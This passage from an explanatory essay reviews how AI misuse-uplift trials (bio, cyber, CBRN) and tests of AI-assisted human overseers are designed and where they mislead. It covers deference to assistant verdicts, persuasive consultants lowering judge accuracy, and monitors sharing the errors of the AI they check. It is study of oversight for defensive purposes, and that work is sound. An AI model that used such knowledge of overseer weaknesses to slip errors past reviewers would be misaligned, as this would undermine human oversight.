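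The third trial dealt with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned it from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants varied in technical skill, and a randomly chosen half received AI tools. Participants tried to complete three chains of security challenges, each representing a whole attack.

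Most estimates of uplift in chain completion were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provided little evidence about its effect. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, so Aguirre and colleagues suggested that AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally throughout.

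### Why the answers differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two biology studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is a reasonable reading, but the studies differ in other ways too:

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
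|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices | 57 novices | 157 people of varying skill |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Questions and computer tasks | Security challenges |
| Main result | Completing three tasks | Accuracy | Completing a whole chain |
| AI safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On, but few people reported difficulty | On, and half of the AI users met refusals |

Measuring different outcomes could produce much of the contrast even if the AI gave equally good advice. Suppose a job has a planning step and a hands-on step. Without AI, 20 per cent of beginners succeed at the planning, and 10 per cent of those then succeed at the hands-on step. An AI raises success in planning to 80 per cent but doesn't help with the hands-on step. Researchers who measure only planning will find an uplift of 60 percentage points, while those who measure completion of the whole job will find an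 uplift of 6 points, from 2 to 8 per cent.

Speed is also easy to misread. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable. If AI enabled some slow novices to finish, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figure would understate the benefit.

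What the control group receives matters as well. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper behind one long virology task, and the uplift disappeared. People without AI scored 58 per cent and people with it 53. The researchers think the paper had already done what the AI would otherwise have done, which was to find the key source. (They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

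Some developers judge a new model's risk against that of existing AIs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that anyone can already download. Among 13 such models, Beam ranked first on one test of biological knowledge, tied for third on another and ranked eighth on two more. These tests measure the models alone, but an uplift trial could similarly compare people using a new model with people using an existing one.

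Even a defensible comparison can mislead a reader who overlooks what the new model is being compared with. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed with internet search, 30 per cent with an older AI and 35 per cent with a new one. The new model's uplift is 25 points over search but only 5 points over the older AI. The 5-point figure shows what one more release adds. But if every developer reports only that kind of figure, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that goes unreported. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about this "boiling frog" problem.

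Results can also depend on whether people use AI to start a piece of work or to improve it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model at Amazon. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for misusing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Nobody carried out a plan. Specialists scored each plan without knowing whether the participant had used AI.

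The participants formed three groups. One planned with the AI from the start, one planned with public sources only, and the third planned with public sources on the first day and revised the plan with the AI on the second. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was significant and large enough both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the uplift in radiological plans met that standard. After the company added safeguards, a retest found no material uplift.

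Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the AI, so the measured gain from revising includes whatever people would have gained from more time and a second look. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem. A field had to pass both tests to count as showing material uplift, so extra time alone could not have produced that finding. But a fourth group that revised without AI would have shown how much the AI added on the second day.

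The same study shows that good answers from an AI may produce little uplift. Specialists rated between 19 and 69 per cent of the conversations they sampled as equal to expert instruction, depending on the field, but the study found no material uplift in three of the four fields.

### Changing models, changing users and leaks

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to define a realistic control group now that AI is part of so many ordinary tools. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the control group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. That gives a clear comparison, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI. Hong and colleagues also stopped both groups from posting on forums or sending emails, although a real novice could ask people for help.

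People in the control group can also get hold of the AI. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients who aren't given the drug usually can't obtain it. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for studying, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out secret use, but most people on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat. They may also have had less reason to try hard than someone with a real goal. Paskov and colleagues note that rewards make effort more realistic but also make cheating more tempting.

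A model can change during a trial, sometimes without notice. Paskov and colleagues consider this the problem most specific to AI. One interviewee found that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If the groups run at the same time and everyone with AI gets the update together, the comparison remains fair, but it estimates the effect of a changing product. In the laboratory trial, for example, participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. If some people finish before an update and others start after it, researchers can't treat them as having had the same AI.

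Users' skill with AI also changes. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift at first but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret pictures and much of the work depended on what things looked like. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

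In that trial, people who used the AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and the benefit. The result is weak evidence about whether practice would help, because the heavy users may include both skilled users and people who asked more questions because they were struggling.

Participants also know whether they have the AI, because researchers can't give the control group a convincing fake. Knowing this may affect how hard they work and how long they persist. Kelly and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for the control group, which at least prevents the effect of a better interface from being mistaken for the effect of AI.

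Their 33 guidelines also recommend a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. According to the guidelines, detecting a difference in uplift between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as detecting the uplift itself. This is because each group's uplift is estimated from half the sample, and the errors in both estimates add up. If Aguirre and colleagues' 157 participants had been divided evenly between novices and technical people, and completion rates were between 20 and 50 per cent, the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have a standard error of about 13 to 16 points. The trial therefore gives very little evidence that novices gained more. As with test accommodations, even a clear difference would not show whether the AI had simply done the work for them.

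By the time researchers publish a trial, the models in it are usually out of date. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and Righetti writes that four leading models came out while it was running. Researchers can run a new model on a set of test questions within days, but a new trial needs new participants. All three trials used models from 2025, so they can't show how much today's models would help. Reflection AI tested 13 downloadable models on a 2026 version of the test about human pathogens, and they scored between 48 and 61 per cent on their own, compared with 41 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' novices with AI.

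### When people will not work without AI

A trial also needs people who agree to go without the AI. METR had difficulty with this when it studied experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. In the first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

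The developers misjudged the effect. According to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, they expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Asking people how much AI helps them is therefore a poor substitute for a control group.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, AI now seemed to cut task time by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase.

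METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

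Withholding a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours each with it. AI cuts the total time by 45 per cent, from 80 hours to 44. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will find no effect. The trial still assigns the submitted tasks at random, so its result is correct for those tasks but badly wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

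Some developers also abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

METR is considering several changes. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, so that people would agree to work without AI. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding the ones where AI helps most but would be less realistic than letting them do their own work. Or it could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce withholding but make recruitment harder, because someone who won't do half their work without AI is unlikely to risk having to do all of it that way.

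Studies of misuse may face the same difficulty as more people use AI to search and learn. A trial that takes AI away from regular users measures a different effect from one that gives it to newcomers, because regular users may have forgotten, or never learned, how to manage without it. Developers who want to compare outcomes with and without a new model may find fewer suitable people each year for the group without it.

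### Three useful additions

Suppose researchers add two conditions to an ordinary uplift trial of a written task and get these results:

| Condition | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Novices with internet search | 10 |
| Novices offered the AI | 30 |
| Novices offered the AI after a month of practice with it | 45 |
| AI alone | 60 |

The ordinary trial consists of the first two rows and gives an uplift of 20 points. The AI alone scored twice as high as the novices who used it, so they could have doubled their score by pasting in the task and submitting the reply. If people learned to do this, the uplift could rise to 50 points without any improvement in the model. If the AI alone had scored 15 per cent, the novices' 30 per cent would have to come partly from what they added, such as better questions or information from elsewhere.

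Zhang and colleagues' AI-alone results were valuable because researchers in a laboratory can test the AI alone only on the parts of the work that end in text or data. For example, they can test whether a model writes a good plan for growing cells, but not whether it can grow them.

The row for trained users shows how far people get with practice. It also separates how well people use AI now from how well they would use it a few years after a model's release, two questions that one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought researchers often confuse. Later skill often matters more when a developer chooses safeguards. A month of practice can only approximate a few years of ordinary use, but testing people after that month is better than assuming that novices will never improve.

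Researchers could attribute the extra 15 points to skill with the AI only if the month of practice didn't also teach people the subject. They could have people practice on unrelated tasks and give the search group a month of practice with search tools. Hong and colleagues gave all participants the same four-hour introduction to AI before dividing them into groups. The introduction can't explain a difference between the groups, but the study can't show how much the training mattered without an untrained or better-trained group for comparison.

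Measuring people's baseline skill before they get the AI makes the estimate more precise. If baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores within each group, adjusting for them removes about half (0.7²) of the unexplained variance. This improves precision roughly as much as doubling the number of participants. Kelly and colleagues also recommend measuring skill in the subject and skill with AI before random assignment, then balancing the groups on both.

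A baseline measure can also show whether AI replaces an ability or adds to it. In the laboratory trial, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The link was almost equally strong in the internet group (odds ratio 1.95) and the AI group (1.84), and a direct test found no sign of a difference, although the link was statistically significant only in the internet group. AI access didn't seem to make up for weaker reasoning on that task.

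### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics of the laboratory trial object that novices are the wrong people to study. Some past attackers with biological weapons had scientific training. Someone with partial expertise may need help with only one or two steps, can ask precise questions and may recognise a bad answer. The critics argue that a model will help such people long before it can take a beginner through a whole project, so researchers who wait for uplift among novices will notice the danger too late.

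The evidence on who gains more from AI is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that basic university training in biology may help people benefit from AI, so Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course for every field except nuclear. But Aguirre and colleagues estimated a larger effect for novices, and previous biology experience didn't clearly change the effect of AI in the laboratory trial. The trial's participants were almost all beginners, though, so it couldn't show how AI would affect a trained biologist.

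One argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber specialists. If there are a thousand novices for every specialist, and the same small share of each group intends harm, raising novices' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points adds as many expected successes as raising specialists' chance by 10 percentage points. Novice trials also test whether AI could remove the need for training, a possibility that has worried policymakers in particular.

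This reply justifies studying novices, but it also makes a statistically insignificant result less reassuring. A trial of 153 people is too small to detect an increase of 0.01 points. If such small increases matter because there are so many novices, a trial can rule out a large uplift without showing whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers therefore need evidence about both groups, but trials with experts are harder to run. Righetti points out that experts are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define than success in an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ widely in what they know, so two small groups could easily be unequal by chance. Researchers could reduce that problem by testing each expert both with and without AI, as long as what experts learn from the AI doesn't carry over to the tasks they do without it.

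## What do tests of AI-assisted overseers measure?

In an overseer evaluation, people check an AI, whereas in an uplift study they use AI to do a task. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks. Overseers may need help because an AI can write more than they have time to read, or work in fields they don't know. The obvious helper is another AI, or another copy of the same one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that this can become circular, because people turn to AI where their own judgement is weak but need that judgement to tell whether the AI is reliable.

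Suppose a developer has an AI that summarises court rulings, and pays human overseers to decide whether each summary is accurate. A second AI, the assistant, compares each summary with the ruling and judges it "accurate" or "inaccurate". The overseer sees this verdict and then gives the final one.

### Two overseers with the same score

The developer tests two overseers, Peter and Hana, on 100 summaries that lawyers have already checked. The assistant's verdict is right on 90 of them. Peter always follows it, so he scores 90. Hana makes up her own mind. She gives the right answer on 84 of the 90 summaries where the assistant is right, and on 6 of the 10 where it is wrong, so she also scores 90.

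If the assistant's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, perhaps because the rulings now come from another country, Peter will score 60. Hana will score 80, because she will still be right on 84/90 of the 60 summaries the assistant gets right (56) and on six tenths of the 40 it gets wrong (24).

This assumes that Hana keeps judging as she did before. She might become more suspicious once she noticed more mistakes, or the new mistakes might be harder to spot. But nobody could have predicted any difference between the two overseers from their original scores.

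With these rates, Hana improves on the assistant only when its accuracy is below 90 per cent. If its accuracy rose to 98 per cent, Peter would score 98 and Hana about 93, because she would overrule more right verdicts than wrong ones.

### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how well people tell two kinds of case apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Here the thing to detect is a wrong verdict from the assistant:

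- The **hit rate**, *H*, is the share of the assistant's wrong verdicts that the overseer rejects. Hana's is 6/10, or 0.6.
- The **false-alarm rate**, *F*, is the share of its right verdicts that the overseer rejects. Hana's is 6/90, or about 0.067.
- **Sensitivity** is how well the overseer tells wrong verdicts from right ones.
- The **criterion** is how suspicious the overseer has to be before rejecting a verdict.

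The theory assumes that each verdict arouses some amount of suspicion, and that wrong verdicts arouse more on average. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of verdict. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and the criterion is a cut-off measured from the midpoint between them:

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F) \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

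The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.067) is about −1.50. Hana's sensitivity is therefore about 1.75 and her criterion about 0.62. The positive criterion means that she tends to trust the assistant when she is in doubt.

Someone with Hana's sensitivity could get quite different results by being more or less suspicious:

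| Criterion | Wrong verdicts rejected, of 10 | Right verdicts rejected, of 90 | Final verdicts right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 81 |
| 0.62 (Hana) | 6 | 6 | 90 |
| 1.25 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 92 |

The last row gives the highest total that anyone with Hana's sensitivity can reach. If the developer paid a bonus for overall accuracy, she would earn the most by letting more of the assistant's mistakes through. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best criterion, which depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how bad each kind of overseer mistake is. When nine verdicts in ten are right, a criterion of 0 is best only if accepting a wrong verdict is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

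Peter's rates are both 0, and *z*(0) is minus infinity, so the formula gives no value for his sensitivity. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also use, adds a half to each count and one to each number of cases. Peter's rates become 0.5/11 and 0.5/91, which gives him a sensitivity of 0.85, although he never distinguished wrong verdicts from right ones. The correction misleads here because there are far fewer wrong verdicts than right ones. Adding amounts in proportion to the number of cases of each kind would correctly give him a sensitivity of 0.

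A tester could also measure how well Peter detects faulty summaries, rather than wrong verdicts. That is a sensible way to measure how Peter and the assistant perform together, but Peter's sensitivity would then be exactly the assistant's. To find out what Peter adds, the tester has to split the results by whether the assistant was right.

### Early experiments

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In sandwiching, researchers choose tasks on which an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without help from specialists, and the researchers then compare the results with answers they know to be right. This puts the ordinary people in the position everyone may be in later, when no specialist can check the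 AI.

The participants chatted with a language model about hard exam questions and about stories of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. In the percentages of right answers below, the lower AI score comes from asking the question directly, and the higher one from picking the best of 20 reasoned answers.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI | Expected if people answer what they know and otherwise follow the AI |
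|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57 | 57 to 66 | 75 | 76 to 80 |
| Timed reading | 49 | 59 to 67 | 77 | 72 to 77 |

People and AI together did much better than either alone. The last column, which is calculated and not from the experiment, shows that they could have done so without ever catching the AI in a mistake. The calculation assumes that people either know an answer or guess among four options, and that the AI is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on those they do. Someone who scores 57 per cent alone would know about 43 per cent of the answers. If they followed the AI on the rest, their total score would be close to the one observed.

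Recchia and colleagues came to a similar suspicion when they reanalysed the exam questions and found that people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the AI. They suggest that much of the success came from people answering what they knew and deferring to the AI on everything else. The pattern might also arise because people chat longer about harder questions. Either way, a strategy that depends on people knowing answers the AI gets wrong will become less useful as models make fewer mistakes.

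The experiment was also very small. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and excluded one from each group. Those two scored 84 and 89 per cent unaided, and the design required people who didn't already know the material. The others saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer wouldn't. On the exam questions, access to the AI raised their average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent, more than it raised their accuracy. When the group's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99 per cent, only 81 per cent of the answers were right.

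In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticise code written by other models. The critics found more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but they also invented some. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors reduced false alarms and so raised the team's sensitivity above the critic's, an improvement that a test that counted only hits would miss.

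*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of helping a judge. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. In a consultancy, one model argues for a single answer, and the researchers choose in advance whether that answer is right or wrong. When the judges were language models, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A judge who always agrees with a consultant that is right half the time scores 50 per cent, so researchers can detect deference that an ordinary accuracy score would hide.

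### When the AI is usually right

Real overseers will mostly deal with an AI that they know is right far more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues therefore told their participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. They ran two experiments with two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. The AI's own answer was right on three quarters of the questions.

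In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They were right 55 per cent of the time before the chat and 71 per cent after it, significantly less than the AI's 75 per cent. Half of them also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the chat. That group scored 73 per cent after it and the other group 69 per cent, but the first group did not improve significantly more than the second.

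Each person got one question on which the AI's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (38 per cent) answered it correctly. Judging from the overall score, they were right about 82 per cent of the time when the AI was right. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.6, compared with Hana's 1.75. The people who had read both arguments did better on the questions where the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

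Even those 72 successes weren't all due to the overseer. When Recchia and colleagues read the conversations, they found that in 20 of them the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer. In four, people seemed to have chosen the opposite of what they intended, and in six they had learned nothing useful. In 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. By this count, people's questioning helped them catch about one in five of the AI's mistakes. They might catch fewer with a newer model that contradicts itself less.

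The second experiment gave overseers much better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research on each. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written. Those without the list scored 74 per cent, those with it scored 73, and GPT-4 alone scored 75.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50 and 58. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group and 4 among the people who saw only the AI's answers. If each person who saw only the answers had an independent 74 per cent chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6. Their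 scores were closer together than that, as one would expect if they mostly repeated the same AI's answers. The group of ten was small and not randomly chosen, but its results suggest that seeing the AI's answers brought both weak and strong researchers to the AI's own level.

After researching the questions, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. People may have found support for one true claim in the answer and taken it as support for the conclusion. Alternatively, online sources may have been misleading on the questions the AI got wrong. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to know how people who never saw the AI's answer did on the same questions.

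### Evidence or a verdict?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 88 per cent of the time, and individual people alone were right 75 per cent of the time.

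The researchers then concentrated on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. It was right on only 60 per cent of these. Different groups of people saw different parts of its output, and one group saw none of it:

| What people saw | % right when the AI was right | % right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71 | 62 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79 | 64 |
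| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86 | Significantly below 62 |

The AI's full output helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly raise the overall score. Quoted evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. People with that evidence scored 73 per cent overall. Jain and colleagues give 69 per cent for people without help, but their separate figures for when the AI was right and wrong imply about 67, so the gain was between 4 and 6 points.

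Signal detection analysis separates two effects that look similar in the first column. Showing people a verdict made them agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right, which is mainly a change in their criterion for agreeing. Showing them evidence made them better at detecting the AI's mistakes, raising their sensitivity from about 0.9 to 1.2.

In the first row, people who never saw the AI's output were right on 71 per cent of the sentences it got right and 62 per cent of those it got wrong. The AI therefore tended to make mistakes on sentences that people also found harder. An overseer who does badly when the AI is wrong hasn't necessarily deferred to it. To find out, the tester needs the unaided score on the same cases.

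Jain and colleagues also built a joint system that used the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote among several people when it wasn't. The system was right on 89 per cent of all sentences when the people worked unaided and 91 per cent when they saw the quoted evidence, compared with 88 per cent for the AI alone. This is a case of complementarity, though the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. They also opened the final experiment to people who had practised in earlier ones.

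Practice changed the results substantially. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 83 per cent on the full set, up from 75. The quoted evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them do worse. A developer who measured the assistant's benefit with newcomers and relied on that measurement for experienced staff would have been wrong about both the size and the direction of its effect.

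Much of the joint system's success came from the AI's ability to signal when it was unsure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence more clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose one assistant is right on 90 of 100 cases and equally confident about all of them. Another is right on only 85 but marks 20 cases as doubtful, including 12 of its 15 mistakes. An overseer who follows the second assistant on the other 80 cases gets 77 right. If the overseer, working alone, can judge 70 per cent of the doubtful cases correctly, that adds 14, for a total of 91, compared with 90 from following the first assistant on every case. A higher assisted score may therefore reflect a better-designed assistant, with no change in the overseer's skill.

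### People also reject good advice

Overseers can fail in ways other than deferring too much. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They also used signal detection, but counted following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. This gives the same sensitivity as the definitions above but reverses the sign of the criterion.

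People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 66 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. In the terms used for Hana, that is a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.66, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4. Most people were reluctant to change their minds. A tester who looked only at wrong advice would have mistaken that reluctance for skill, and one who looked only at right advice would mistake deference for skill. Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis of one-way advice also supports reporting both rates, because it found that people differ in deference as well as judgement.

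Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently and that a second person decide when they disagree. They calculated that in all ten datasets this beat giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Part of the gain may come from the extra labour, since the second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

The improvement also depended on the AI being right 77 per cent of the time. The independent method was about 10 points more accurate than giving people advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so it was worse at catching the AI's failures. If those differences stayed the same, the method would lose its overall advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 per cent.

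### When both AIs make the same mistake

An overseer with an assistant deals with two AIs, the one under review and the one that helps. The most important factor is how often both are wrong about the same case. Suppose 20 of the 100 court summaries are faulty, and the developer can choose between two assistants that are each right 90 per cent of the time. One assistant's mistakes are unrelated to those of the AI that wrote the summaries, while the other tends to misread the same passages as that AI.

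| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries the assistant approves, of 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound summaries it rejects, of 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Right verdicts, of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Faulty summaries Peter approves | 2 | 10 |
| Faulty summaries Hana approves | 2 | 5 |

Peter's accuracy is 90 per cent with either assistant, but he lets through five times as many faulty summaries with the one that shares the writer's mistakes. Hana would approve about 5 faulty summaries if she were as good at catching shared mistakes as any others, but she probably isn't. If the assistant wrongly rejects a sound summary, the disagreement between the two AIs gives her a reason to look again, but if it approves a faulty one, the two AIs seem to confirm each other and nothing alerts her to the mistake.

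Her own mistakes may also overlap with theirs, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

It is therefore important to split the results both by whether the output was faulty and by whether the assistant was right. The most important group is the faulty outputs that the assistant approved, because an overseer could score well overall by rejecting the assistant's unnecessary warnings, yet miss nearly every fault that both AIs missed.

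The human experiments provide little direct evidence about the effect of mistakes shared by the assistant and the AI under review. Bowman and colleagues' participants questioned the same model whose answers they were trying to check. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the suggestions for checking them, and specialists thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would help a non-specialist's research. Neither group compared this with help from an unrelated model, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from shared mistakes. A direct test would have overseers check the same outputs with two equally accurate assistants, one closely related to the AI under review and one not.

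### Isolating the person's contribution

The simplest useful design adds a control group that judges the same cases without the assistant, as Jain and colleagues did. If unaided people catch 62 per cent of the faults that the assistant misses, and assisted people catch 40 per cent, the assistant has misled the assisted group. If both groups catch 40 per cent, the faults are hard to see, and better training may help more than warnings about trusting AI. Like an uplift trial, this design measures the assistant's effect on a group, not on any one person.

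A tester can learn about individuals by asking each person for a verdict before showing the assistant's, and again afterwards. Recchia and colleagues did this, and several of Berger and colleagues' datasets come from tests of this kind. Comparing the two verdicts shows who changes a wrong answer to a right one, who changes a right answer to a wrong one, and who never changes. But people who have already given an answer may defend it, so the test may show less deference than there would be in ordinary work, where people see the assistant's verdict from the start.

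Neither design makes the assistant's right and wrong verdicts equally hard to judge. A tester can do this by randomly choosing which overseers see a right verdict on a case and which see a wrong one, as researchers do in consultancy. Any difference between the two groups then comes from the verdict, not the case. But Recchia and colleagues note that a model told to defend a wrong answer may do it poorly, which would make its mistakes easier to catch than genuine ones. A model may also refuse. Peh and colleagues' model would not state falsehoods about a candidate's materials, so they used software to insert errors into its drafts. The errors were realistic because they were based on kinds common in machine-written summaries, but an assistant would not necessarily share them.

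Every design needs enough wrong verdicts to estimate the hit rate precisely. Hana's hit rate of 0.6 comes from ten cases and has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 96 wrong verdicts, which means about 960 summaries if the assistant is right nine times in ten. The developer could save time by making half of the assistant's verdicts wrong, but overseers would soon stop trusting the assistant. Their hit rate would rise because their criterion had changed, and the result would overstate how often they would catch a rare mistake in real work. A compromise is to keep mistakes fairly rare, spread them over many sessions and report sensitivity along with the hit rate.

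### Certifying the pair or the person

A developer might want to certify that an overseer and an assistant together reach a certain standard, because the final verdict affects the public no matter who contributed the skill behind it. On this view, Hana has no claim to special treatment, since replacing Peter with her would lower the score from 98 to 93 when the assistant is right 98 per cent of the time. The developer can also improve the arrangement without making any individual more skilled, for example by sending people only the cases where the AI has low confidence. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat oversight as the work of several layers of people. One person may correct single outputs while another watches for a gradual decline that isn't visible in any single case.

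If this were the only standard, Peter would pass even though he contributes nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect responsibility for it. If Peter's signature persuades others that someone has checked the summaries, he may do more harm than having no one in his role.

The alternative is to certify that a person can catch the assistant's failures. The Parliament Magazine opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes testing, for each high-risk use of AI, whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct bad advice. The main argument for such a test is that the assistant's accuracy may fall unnoticed, because real work has no answer key. Hana's hit rate gives some indication of what will happen then, but a joint score of 90 gives none.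 Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers for such tests to become harder to obtain as AI improves, so developers may have to rely increasingly on what they learned about people from easier cases.

Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight is compatible with both views. They distinguish taking over when an AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, their term for complementarity. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a requirement for effective human oversight, because without it there would be little reason to keep people in most decisions. That seems too strong if complementarity means higher accuracy. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. With the 98 per cent assistant, Hana would correct about 1.2 wrong verdicts in every 100 and overrule about 6.5 right ones. Like Dr Novak, she could lower the accuracy and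 still be worth employing. For that to be true of Hana, the mistakes she caught would have to be, on average, more than about five and a half times as harmful as the ones she made.

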